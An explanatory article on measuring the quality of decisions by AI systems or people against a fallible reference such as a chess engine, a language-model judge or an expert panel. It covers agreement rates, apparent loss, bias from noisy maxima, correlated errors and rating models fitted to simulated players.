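# Scoring AI decisions against a fallible model or expert panel, and estimating the error of the score

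## What is being measured when the best decision is unknown

Evaluating a decision-maker means comparing the choices it made with the choices it should have made. A spelling test has an answer key, but the right choice is usually unknown for a chess move, a bet in poker, a decision to send a patient to hospital or an answer to an open question. Evaluators then use the best substitute available, such as a stronger program, a language model that grades the work of other systems, or a panel of experts. This substitute is called the reference, and the AI system or person it scores is called the agent. Because the reference also makes mistakes, an evaluator cannot tell from a poor score alone whether the agent or the reference was wrong.

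### Decisions and their outcomes

Each decision could be graded by its outcome instead of against a reference, but outcomes depend partly on luck, so a reckless decision can score higher than a good one.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect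 Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They found an effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, against 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, though the comparison is rough because the two designs compute this figure differently. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

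Baron and Hershey name two circumstances in which outcomes are legitimate evidence about a decision. One is when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad reason. The other is when the evaluator can learn something about the probabilities from a run of similar decisions. Luck evens out over a long enough run, but the run may have to be very long. *Performance and Prediction* (Haworth, Regan and Di Fatta, 2010) points out a further problem in chess, which is that the result of a game depends on the behaviour of both players. A single game contains dozens of move decisions, and a reference can score each of them.

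### Two kinds of reference

Some references give every option a value. A chess engine does this in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), and in the right mode it can value up to 50 moves in a position, which covers practically every reasonable one. Haworth, Biswas and Regan, in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, stress that these values are only best estimates, even though the top engines play far better than any human. The values change as the engine searches deeper, and different engines give different values for the same position. The exception is endgame positions with few pieces, where the reference is infallible because researchers have computed tables of the exact result.

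Other references give only a verdict or a label. *From Days to Minutes* (2026), for example, scored an AI agent that triages remotely monitored patients against the majority vote of three clinicians. Language-model judges mostly give verdicts or labels too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) divides their work into picking the better of two answers and grading each answer separately as correct or incorrect. A verdict carries less information than a value because trivial and ruinous mistakes each count as one failure.

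### Loss, bias and spread

Let V be the real value of an option, meaning the result it would bring on average given what the agent could know at the time. The true loss of a decision is what the agent gave up by not choosing the best option:

true loss = V(best option) − V(chosen option)

It is zero for a perfect choice and never negative. Nobody can normally observe it. What an evaluator can compute is the apparent loss, which puts the reference's estimates, R, in place of the real values:

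apparent loss = R(option the reference values most) − R(chosen option)

Scoring an agent's decision against a fallible model or expert panel can introduce two errors, because the reference may misjudge the value of the agent's choice and may also rank the wrong option first.

An evaluation averages such figures over many decisions, and two different things can then be the matter with the average. It can be off in a consistent direction, which is bias:

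bias = (average of the estimate over many repetitions) − (true value)

Or it can jump about from one repetition to the next. The variance measures this spread:

variance = average of (estimate − the estimate's own average)²

For an average over n independent decisions, whose individual values have standard deviation s (the square root of their variance), the typical size of the jump is the standard error:

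standard error = s / √n

A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, if one drew the sample again and again, about 95% of such ranges would contain the average that the sample estimates. For large samples:

95% confidence interval = estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

Suppose an agent's apparent loss over 400 chess positions averages 12 centipawns, with a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 40/√400 = 2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 16. This interval reflects sampling error in the average apparent loss, but not the difference between apparent and true loss. The calculation also treats the decisions as independent. Moves from the same game usually follow a common plan, and accounting for this clustering makes the interval wider.

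For references that give verdicts, two rates describe the quality of the reference itself:

sensitivity = good decisions the reference passes / all good decisions

specificity = bad decisions the reference rejects / all bad decisions

Estimating them requires trusted labels, which are verdicts on some of the decisions from a more expensive source that the evaluator accepts as correct. The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients, of whom 51 have the condition and 169 do not. The test is positive in 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3% (confidence interval 74.3% to 93.2%), and negative in 168 of the 169, a specificity of 99.4%. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives Youden's J, here about 0.86. At J = 0, the test is positive equally often in people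 with and without the condition, so it carries no information about who has it.

Published evaluations don't all define sensitivity and specificity the same way, so readers have to check which definitions each one uses. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), sensitivity is the share of *failures* that a judge detects, which is specificity under the definitions above.

### Agreement, apparent loss and true quality

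Evaluation reports tend to conflate three quantities. Agreement is how often the agent's choice matches the reference's. Apparent loss is how much worse the agent's choices are than the reference's, according to the values the reference assigns. True quality is how good the agent's choices actually are, which is what readers want to know.

Agreement and apparent loss can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose one chess player departs from the engine's first choice in half of all positions, losing 2 centipawns each time, and another departs from it in only 5%, losing 300 each time. The second player agrees with the engine more often but has an average apparent loss of 15 centipawns, compared with 1 for the first. Simple move-matching also penalises a player for choosing a different move of equal value.

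Overall agreement can also be misleading when one type of case is rare. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* constructs two sets of clinical notes. In each set, a judge agrees with clinicians 90% of the time and misses five unsafe notes. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe notes in the set where they are common, but none in the set that contains only five.

The FDA guidance notes that two tests can agree and both be wrong. Agreement will be poor whether a new test is better than the one it is compared with or simply bad, and no statistical method can tell these cases apart without outside information. The guidance therefore reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with the best available method of establishing the truth, and recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" for all other comparisons. The chess literature has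 a similar convention. Haworth and colleagues call their measure "average difference" rather than "average error" because the engine itself may be wrong.

### A reference that is right nine times in ten

This example shows how much agreement with a reference can differ from accuracy. Suppose the reference picks the right option in 90 of 100 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option.

Suppose the reference is right on 90 of 100 decisions, each with two options, and an agent's score is how often it agrees with the reference. A perfect agent scores 90%, because it disagrees with the reference on the 10 decisions the reference gets wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes independent of the reference's, scores 82%. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of decisions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which also counts as agreement because each decision has only one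 wrong option. An agent that makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference is also right 90% of the time, but it scores 100%.

| Agent | Truly right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistakes never coincide with the reference's | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistakes independent of the reference's | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Mistakes identical to the reference's | 90% | 10% | 100% |

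The last three agents are equally good, and their scores span 20 points. All four rows follow from one formula:

agreement = 1 − a − r + 2s

where a is the agent's error rate, r the reference's, and s the share of decisions that both get wrong. A perfect agent has a = s = 0 and scores 1 − r. Any other agent beats that score as soon as s exceeds a/2. In words, an agent that shares more than half of its own mistakes with the reference outranks an agent that makes none. (With more than two options the two can be wrong in different ways, and agreement comes out somewhat lower.)

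Medical statisticians know the 81 + 1 structure well. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* describes the apparent true positives in a study as the patients on whom both tests are correctly positive plus those on whom both are falsely positive. Fiedler gives the version for judges:

pass rate = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

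If the agent's true accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are all 0.9, the formula gives 0.82. As long as sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, an imperfect judge multiplies the true differences between agents by J. Here J is 0.8, so the true gap of 10 points between the perfect agent and the independent one appears as 8 points, and their order stays the same.

Sensitivity and specificity change when an agent makes the same mistakes as the reference. The reference then passes all of the agent's choices, right and wrong, so sensitivity is 100%, specificity is 0% and Youden's J is zero. The reference is right as often as before, but it can't distinguish this agent's right choices from its wrong ones. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on both the reference and the agent, and a figure measured on one agent may not hold for another. How often real references and agents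 share mistakes has to be measured, but Haworth, Biswas and Regan list as a drawback of chess engines that they tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) reaches the same two conclusions for classifiers in general: independent errors in the reference usually make a classifier look worse than it is, and strongly correlated errors make it look better. The distortion grows when one class is rare. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of positive cases, positives make up 10% of all cases, and the reference is right 90% of the time on each class, with independent errors. In Foody's model, the classifier then appears to find only 50% of positives, because half of the cases that the reference labels positive are really negative. The 90% assumption is not especially pessimistic, since Foody cites disagreement between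 expert labellers of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing.

### Three sources of error

The gap between a reported score and the agent's true quality has three sources, and they respond to different remedies.

The sample is one source of error. An evaluator scores a few hundred decisions but wants to draw conclusions about all decisions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates the two aims, which ExecutiveGov summarises as measuring accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and measuring accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. Sampling error here means the difference between those two accuracies.

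The reference can also contain random noise. For example, a language-model judge may pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next. The JCGM, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. Its average is generally assumed to be zero.

The remaining error is systematic, meaning that the reference makes the same error every time it scores the same decision. For example, a chess engine run on a single thread from a cold start returns identical values on every run, so its values have no random noise, but they can still be wrong.

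Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. Chess results published by Haworth and colleagues in 2010 follow this pattern closely: their estimate of playing skill had a standard deviation of 0.0100 for a group of players with 12,751 positions and 0.0068 for another with 29,611. But they also note that when the player is right and the engine is wrong, the method counts the error against the player, so measured skill is somewhat lower than actual skill. Scoring more positions does not correct this underestimate; in the FDA's words, a larger study "will do nothing to reduce bias".

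The perfect agent from the example has an expected score of 90% over 100 decisions, with a standard error of 3 points. Over 10,000 decisions, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and a typical interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. The larger sample narrows the interval but does not move it closer to the true figure of 100%.

Random errors average out over many decisions only if upward and downward errors can cancel, and often they cannot. When a judge misjudges a good decision, it can only fail it, so these errors all lower the score. Estimated values have a related problem, because apparent loss is measured from the highest estimate, which tends to belong to an option overvalued by chance. Suppose two moves are exactly equal and the reference misvalues each by +10 or −10 centipawns at random. In a quarter of cases, the agent's move will appear 20 centipawns worse than the other. The average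 apparent loss is therefore 5 centipawns when the true loss is zero, and scoring more positions does not reduce it.

Running the reference several times on the *same* decision does help against noise. If the reference in the example errs independently on each run, the majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time, and the perfect agent's score rises from 90% to 97.2%. If its mistakes are systematic, all three runs give the same answer and the score stays at 90%. Only trusted labels can expose systematic errors, and the methods for correcting a score also rely on such labels.

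When two agents are compared under one reference, its systematic error cancels only if it errs equally on both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) takes from epidemiology the result that the difference in signed error between the groups biases a comparison, whatever the reference's overall accuracy. If two agents are both right 80% of the time, and a judge with 90% specificity recognises 90% of the first agent's good answers but only 80% of the second's, Fiedler's formula gives them scores of 74% and 66%, an 8-point gap between equally accurate agents. Such a gap can arise even if the judge treats both agents identically on every task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which compares successive versions of an agent, points out that a new version may solve tasks whose correct solutions are harder to recognise, so the judge passes a smaller share of its successes.

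## Turning a reference's verdicts into a score

An evaluator who has a reference's values for every option can turn them into a score in several ways. In their comparative review of chess assessment, Haworth and colleagues rank these scores by how much of the information each uses. The simplest counts agreements with the reference's first choice, and the most elaborate models how players of different strengths choose among all the options. The reviewers believe that scores using more of the information are better, but they call this belief intuitive and say it still needs quantifying.

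### Matching the reference's choices

Move matching is the agreement rate from the previous section, computed with the reference's first-listed option as the right answer. It works even when a chess engine reports a forced checkmate instead of a numerical value.

When a player has only one legal move, it always matches the reference's choice, so it changes the score without showing any skill. Matching also counts small and large mistakes the same and gives no credit for an equally good alternative. Some engines list tied moves in random order, so the same game can score differently on two runs.

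Equal-value matching counts any option that ties for the highest value as a match, which removes the problem with ties. It requires the engine to report all the tied options. According to *London Calling*, a blog post on modelling chess decisions, just under 10% of positions have more than one best move. Forced and obvious moves still distort the score.

One option can be easier to find than another of equal value. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) found that when a chess engine rated several moves as equal, players chose the one it listed first significantly more often than the others. They speculate that this move had a higher value at shallow search depths, before the engine searched far enough ahead to find the tie.

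### Average difference

Average difference is the mean apparent loss over all decisions. Zero is a perfect score. With this measure, a blunder raises the score much more than a narrow miss does.

The calculation needs a value for the chosen move, but an engine that analysed only its own preferred move does not supply one. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, suggest forcing the engine to evaluate the chosen move, or searching from the position after it to a depth one move shorter. The shorter depth means that both searches reach the same distance ahead in the game. The comparative review rejects a measure called accumulated gain because it lacks this adjustment. It compares the engine's values before and after a move at the same search depth, so the later search reaches one move further, and the player gets credit or blame for whatever the engine finds there.

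Forced moves and choices between equal options add zeros to the average, so the agent looks better without having shown any skill. *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!* (Haworth, 2007) adds that the measure ignores every option except the best and the chosen one. A one-pawn mistake counts the same in a position with two moves as in one with many, although the two choices may not be equally hard. A player who avoids complications will also tend to score better than one who seeks them out.

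### Scaling by how decided the position is

Average difference also depends on how far ahead or behind the player to move is. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth found that it was almost double its value in near-level positions when the player was 0.51 to 0.60 pawns ahead, and regularly more than double when the player was behind by that much. The paper calls it strange to conclude that strong masters play half as well whenever one side is half a pawn ahead.

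Regan and Haworth had expected such an effect only beyond an advantage of about one pawn, but in more than 150,000 games they saw it all the way down to zero. They therefore gave each small step in value a weight of 1/(1 + |z|), where z is the position's value in pawns at that step, and added up the steps:

scaled difference = ∫ dz / (1 + |z|), from the value of the chosen option to the value of the best one

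If both values have the same sign, the integral is the difference between ln(1 + |best value|) and ln(1 + |chosen value|). If the signs differ, it is the sum of the two logarithms. Dropping from +5 to +4 pawns gives ln 6 − ln 5 = 0.18, whereas dropping from 0 to −1 gives ln 2 = 0.69. This weighting made the average error roughly the same for all sizes of advantage, in all kinds of chess events.

The comparative review gives a different formula, the raw difference divided by ln(1 + pv), where pv is the absolute value of the position. That cannot be right, because pv is zero in a level position, which makes the divisor zero. At pv = 0.01, a loss of 0.40 pawns would become a scaled loss of about 40. Regan's papers consistently give the integral, and in a reply to modolief's forum thread *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, he says that he integrates the scaling factor rather than multiplying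 by it directly. The printed divisor is probably a mistake for the difference of logarithms.

The weight above also depends on the unit used for the advantage. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, writes that a centipawn seems to have five times the impact at an advantage of 20 centipawns as at 100. The weight gives a ratio close to five with advantages in centipawns, but only 2/1.2, or about 1.7, with advantages in pawns. However, the papers plot advantages in pawns and put the added constant close to 1 on that scale.

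The review suggests that people may perceive differences in value relative to the total, that players who are ahead may avoid risky lines, and that engines may detect a win more clearly once it is near. These explanations concern how people play or how engines report values, and none establishes how much a mistake changes the expected result. An alternative in *London Calling* measures that change directly by converting each value into an expected result before subtracting. A slip that would halve a player's chances in a balanced position might only reduce them from 90% to 85% in a strong one. This version is closer to true loss. Regan's weights come from human games, and a program may not show the same pattern.

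### Five decisions scored four ways

Suppose two agents, X and Y, face the same five decisions. Values are in pawns, from the deciding agent's viewpoint.

| Decision | Values of the options | X chooses | Y chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2. Two equal options | 0.00, 0.00 | first listed | second listed |
| 3. Level position | 0.00, −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 4. Decided position | +5.00, +4.00 | +4.00 | +5.00 |
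| 5. Nearly level position | +0.10, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores are:

| Measure | X | Y | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move matching | 60% | 40% | X |
| Equal-value matching | 60% | 60% | tie |
| Average difference | 0.22 | 0.10 | Y |
| Average scaled difference | 0.056 | 0.086 | X |

X leads in move matching only because the engine happened to list X's choice first in decision 2. Y leads on average difference because X gave up a whole pawn in decision 4. Scaling reduces that loss from 1.00 to 0.18, but reduces Y's loss in decision 3 only from 0.40 to 0.34, so X leads again.

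Rules about which decisions to include can change the ranking too. Regan and Haworth leave out positions in which either side is more than three pawns ahead. This rule removes decision 4, and the unscaled average differences become 0.025 for X and 0.125 for Y. An evaluator who chooses the measure or the exclusions after seeing the scores can therefore choose the winner.

### Fitting the agent to simulated players

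The most informative approach looks at all the options and asks what kind of player would have made these choices. Haworth proposed comparing a real player with a family of simulated ones, each a weakened copy of the engine with its own level of competence, c. In their 2010 study of fallible choice, Haworth and colleagues give each option a probability proportional to

(0.1 + apparent loss of the option)^(−c)

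At c = 0 the simulated player chooses at random, and as c grows, its probability of choosing the engine's best move approaches 1. The evaluator starts with a probability for each value of c, often the same for all. After each observed move, the evaluator applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each c by the chance that a player with that c would have made the move, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The score is the average of c, weighted by the final probabilities.

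Suppose there are two candidates, c = 1 and c = 2, each with a starting probability of 50%, and a position whose three moves have apparent losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 pawns. The weaker candidate plays these moves with probabilities of 62.5%, 31.3% and 6.3%, and the stronger one with probabilities of 79.4%, 19.8% and 0.8%. If the agent plays the best move, the probability that it is the stronger player rises to 56%. If it plays the worst, that probability falls to 11%. A forced move leaves it at 50%, because both candidates were certain to play it. An easy choice between one good move and several terrible ones changes it very little.

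The value of c is hard to interpret without linking it to a familiar scale, such as the Elo ratings that chess federations compute from game results. A rating of 2200 marks a master, and a world champion is rated about 2800. Haworth and colleagues found that the average c rose with each higher rating group, from 1.07 for players rated near 2100 to 1.32 for those near 2700.

Regan's version uses two parameters. Sensitivity describes how well a player distinguishes small differences in value, with lower figures meaning finer discrimination. Consistency describes how reliably the player avoids poor moves. If p₀ is the probability of the best move, an inferior move has probability

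p = p₀^α, where α = exp((scaled difference / sensitivity)^consistency)

and the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. A move whose scaled difference equals the sensitivity has α = 2.72, so if the best move has a probability of 60%, this one has 25%. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* and the compendium print a minus sign in front of the exponent. That would make inferior moves more likely than the best one. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, give the correct form.

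To turn a set of moves into a rating, Regan and Biswas proceed as follows:

1. They find the sensitivity and consistency for which the model reproduces the player's match rate and average scaled difference.
2. They calculate the average scaled difference that a player with those parameters would be expected to have on a fixed set of world championship positions, the same for everyone.
3. They convert this figure with a line fitted to players of known strength: rating = 3475 − 13,896 × expected scaled difference.
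4. They use the model's own variance to put error bars on the rating. Earlier tests suggested widening these by a factor of 1.4, since moves are not fully independent and the model is imperfect.

The common set of positions matters because players meet different problems. Without it, somebody who faced harder positions would look weaker. (How difficulty affects the reference's own reliability is a separate question, for a later section.)

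Regan and Biswas tested the method on world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, which they had not used for training. All 21,397 moves gave a rating of 2728, close to the players' average official rating of 2730. Ratings for single performances are much less certain. Vladimir Kramnik's 274 moves in the 2008 match gave a rating of 2534, with an interval from 2246 to 2821, when his official rating was 2772.

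The approach can also explain match rates that look suspicious or poor in isolation. In an 1889 game, all 26 of Weiss's moves from move 8 to move 33 agreed with a modern engine, which would invite an accusation of cheating today. According to the comparative review, the full model's results indicate that the game was unusually forcing and do not support such an accusation. At Montreal in 1979, Anatoly Karpov shared first place despite having the lowest match rate of the ten players, 49.9%. His low rate mostly reflected the positions he faced. Regan and colleagues' model, fitted to world championship games, predicted a rate of 51.1% in those positions, compared with an average of 57.5% in the championship games.

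These conclusions depend on the formula for the probabilities. *London Calling* tests a standard alternative, the multinomial logit model, in which probability falls exponentially with loss, on 10,289 positions from an 1883 tournament in London. Fitting the model to the match rate made it reproduce that rate exactly, at 47.34%, but it predicted an average difference of 0.145 pawns when the actual figure was 0.270. Regan's formula did much better on quantities not used in fitting, such as how often players chose the third-best or fourth-best move. However, Regan's formula still predicted 69 errors of four pawns or more, when the players made 35. An evaluator who fits such a model should check it in the same way.

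A good fit does not mean the engine's values are correct. The player simulation assumes those values, so a separate test is needed to show whether a weak reference still ranks agents correctly.

### The bias from taking a noisy maximum

Noise in the reference's values makes apparent loss too high on average, as the earlier example of two equal moves showed. For normally distributed noise, the size of this bias is easy to work out. Suppose two options have the same real value V. Let the reference's estimates be V + e₁ and V + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the agent chose the first option without knowing these errors, then

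apparent loss = max(V + e₁, V + e₂) − (V + e₁) = max(0, e₂ − e₁)

The difference e₂ − e₁ has mean zero and standard deviation √2 × s. Half the time it is negative and the apparent loss is zero, and the other half it is positive and counts against the agent. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of max(0, variable) is σ/√(2π). Hence

expected apparent loss = √2 × s / √(2π) = s/√π ≈ 0.56s

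although the true loss is zero. With more equal options the bias grows, to 0.85s for three, 1.16s for five and 1.54s for ten. With two options of unequal value it shrinks, and once the better one leads by 2s the bias is only about 0.05s.

The noise can be large compared with the losses evaluators want to measure. ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* lists ten programs' values for one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca. The values range from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Independent noise of that size on each of two equal moves would add about 0.1 pawns to the apparent loss. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the disagreement between programs shifts the values of all moves in a position by the same amount, which cancels when one value is subtracted from another.

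If the reference's errors average zero for every option, the bias in a decision equals the expected highest estimate minus the real value of the best option. This bias does not depend on which option the agent chose, so if two agents are scored on the same decisions, their average differences are biased upward by the same amount and the gap between them is unbiased. If they face different decisions, the gap is biased against the agent with more near-equal options. The gap is also biased if an agent's choices are related to the reference's errors, because mistakes the agent shares with the reference add nothing to its apparent loss.

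Noise in the reference's estimates also affects matching, because two options of equal real value will rarely get exactly equal estimates. Equal-value matching then counts only the option with the higher estimate as a match, so an agent that picks between the two independently of the noise matches only half the time.

One remedy is to use separate estimates for finding the best option and for measuring the loss. The evaluator runs the reference once to identify its preferred option, then runs it again with independent noise to value both that option and the agent's choice. The estimated loss is the new value of the preferred option minus the new value of the agent's choice. If the two options are equally good, this estimate averages zero. Individual estimates can be negative, and the evaluator has to keep them as they are, because replacing them with zero would bring back an upward bias.

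Re-estimation tends to understate the loss, because the first run sometimes prefers an option that isn't really the best, and the agent is then compared with too low a standard. If one of two options is better by exactly s, then on average the ordinary apparent loss is 0.20s too high and the re-estimated loss is 0.24s too low. When the noise is unbiased and unrelated to the agent's choices, the true average loss lies between the expected values of the two estimates, so it is worth reporting both.

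If an engine returns the same value on every run, getting fresh noise requires a different engine or a changed setting, and errors that both runs share will remain. Rollouts estimate a value by simulating many continuations, so new random continuations can supply fresh noise.

Averaging independent estimates of each option also reduces the bias, and averaging four halves it when the options are equal. An evaluator can save computing time by repeating the estimates only for options near the top. Treating all losses below some threshold as zero takes even less computing time, but it removes small real losses along with the noise.

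Simulated players partly protect the score from noise. Noise makes most agents look less skilled than they are, including the players of known strength whose games set the rating scale. If the evaluator scores a new agent with the same engine, at the same depth and on similar positions, the scale already accounts for much of this bias.

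## Testing a reference model for errors

All the scores in the previous section rely on the reference's values without testing whether those values are right. An evaluator can test them by giving the reference more computation, comparing it with a rival reference, trying it on cases with exact solutions, or having people check its verdicts by hand.

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden |
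|---|---|---|
| More computation | Choices and values that change with a deeper search | Errors that persist at every depth |
| Rival reference | Errors that only one of the two makes | Errors that both make |
| Exact solutions | Every error on the solved cases | Errors on kinds of cases that nobody has solved |
| Hand audit | Errors on real cases, often with their cause | Errors the auditors also make, and errors outside the audited cases |

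Rerunning the reference model with more computation and comparing it with rival references are the easiest tests to run because they need no trusted labels, but they only compare one fallible source with another. Exact solutions and audits provide trusted labels for a limited set of cases.

### World champions at eleven search depths

A chess engine searches a certain number of plies (moves by one side) ahead. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) cites a 1982 experiment in which one extra ply made a program more than 200 rating points stronger. If a ranking of players stays the same as the engine searches deeper, it would probably also stay the same under a stronger engine.

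Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) used this reasoning to defend a disputed result. In 2006, Guid and Bratko had used Crafty, a chess engine rated about 2620, to score 14 world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. José Raúl Capablanca came first. Many readers objected that Crafty was weaker than the players and that its 12-ply search was too shallow.

The new study scored the champions' moves in title matches from 1886 to 2006 at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Each player's score was the average difference, so a lower score was better. The researchers left out positions in which both moves had values outside −2 to +2 pawns.

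The scores tended to fall as the depth increased, but players with clearly different scores kept their order. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz held their places at every depth, and even a search of two or three plies ranked the players fairly well. In 100 random subsets of 500 positions per player, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of all combinations of subset and depth. (He also tended to play simple positions, which a later section takes up.)

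Many of the other differences were too small to rank the players. Guid drew 30 random samples of 50 positions for each player, compared the averages for all 91 pairs of players, and corrected for the number of comparisons. The scores differed significantly in 52.7% of the pairs. He calls the test conservative, which is reasonable for Anatoly Karpov, who had more than 5,000 positions. But Bobby Fischer had only about 600, so the 1,500 draws repeated many of them and made his score look more precise than it was.

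The ranking was much more stable than the engine's individual choices. In an experiment that Guid cites, Crafty still changed its preferred move in more than 10% of positions at a depth of 18 plies. Such changes can alter every player's score without altering the ranking if they affect all players about equally.

Guid also warns that values from deeper searches do not approach some true value. In a won position, they tend to keep rising as the search reaches further into the win. The apparent loss from choosing a slower win can therefore grow with depth, even though the player is still winning. So an evaluator who gives the reference more computation should rescore every option at the new depth.

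### Repeating the test with rival engines

Guid and Bratko (2011) repeated the test with three stronger engines: Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. They compared Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz with a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions' games. All three engines, at every depth, gave the same order: Capablanca, the control group, Euwe, Steinitz. The researchers had picked these three players because Crafty separated them clearly from the rest, so the result is good evidence about large differences between players but weak evidence about small ones.

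They also rescored all 14 champions with Rybka 3, at depths of up to 10 plies. They reported on ChessBase that the results closely resembled Crafty's, with two notable exceptions. Fischer did significantly better under Rybka 3, and Garry Kasparov ranked ahead of Karpov. Crafty had ranked Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every depth, so more computation alone would not have exposed this disagreement.

The scores also depended on the engine. Shredder's were close to Crafty's, but those of the two Rybkas differed considerably. Average losses measured by different engines are therefore not comparable. An average loss also does not measure how much stronger the engine is than the player. One reader calculated from Kasparov's average loss of 0.1292 pawns that Crafty should gain a pawn on him every eight moves, which the reader found absurd. Guid and Bratko replied that the scores only measure the average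 difference between the player's choices and the engine's.

A comparison between references is easiest to interpret when only the reference changes. Charles Sullivan analysed 617,446 positions from the champions' entire careers and got a somewhat different ranking from Guid and Bratko's. But he also used different games, ranked players by their best ten years, and limited each search by time instead of depth, so the difference could have several causes. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes a larger analysis by Jean-Marc Alliot of over two million positions from 26,000 games. This analysis is limited in the same way when used to test Crafty, because both the engine and the games are different.

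### Whether a weak judge favours players like itself

Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that Guid and Bratko had only measured which champion played most like Crafty. Their method would rank Crafty itself first, since it never departs from its own choices. Much stronger engines would rank below it because they would choose different moves. Backgammon programs similarly rate their own play as perfect.

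Riis also gave examples of good moves that Crafty marked down. At a depth of 12 plies, it scored Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen as a 0.41-pawn error, although according to Riis the capture was the only clear win. It scored Kasparov's crushing bishop move against Nigel Short as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among the 20 best moves. Riis found no move by Capablanca that Crafty misjudged so completely.

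Bratko and Guid answered with a simple model, published on the same page. Let p be the probability that the player finds the best move, c the probability that the computer does, and n the number of inferior moves. Each inferior move is equally likely when someone errs, and the player's errors are independent of the computer's. The computer then agrees with the player at a rate of

agreement = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

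The earlier two-option calculation can be extended to positions with several inferior moves. Suppose the computer is right 70% of the time and each position has ten inferior moves. Players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time then score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are much too low, but the players are ranked in the correct order, and the player whose accuracy equals the computer's gets no advantage.

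In this model, raising the player's accuracy by one point raises the score by c − (1 − c)/n points, or 0.67 in the example. The score therefore rises with accuracy whenever c is greater than 1/(n + 1), the accuracy of a random choice. With ten inferior moves, a computer that is right only 10% of the time would still rank the players correctly, given enough positions.

Scoring against a weak reference requires more data, however. The true gap between the first two players is 10 points, but the gap measured against the computer is only 6.7. If each player is scored on a separate set of positions, an evaluator needs about four times as many positions as with a perfect reference to tell the two apart with the same confidence.

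The reply assumes that the errors are independent, which Riis disputes. His examples don't refute this assumption by themselves, because the ranking is only wrong if Crafty's mistakes lower some players' scores more than others'. He claims that they affected Kasparov more than Capablanca, but a handful of selected moves can't establish how often this happens. Other engines provide better evidence. They also ranked Capablanca first, so his result was not merely due to a resemblance to Crafty. However, Fischer did better under Rybka 3, which suggests that the choice of engine matters, and Guid and Bratko accept that an engine's style may affect the ranking to a limited extent. Regan and colleagues add that an engine trained on certain players' games might favour those players' style.

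### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests the independence assumption by measuring how often two language models make the same mistake on questions with known answers. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

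Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also add to it, since two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as making the same error. But plausible wrong options are still a problem for an evaluator, because they lead the judge to make the same mistakes as the agent.

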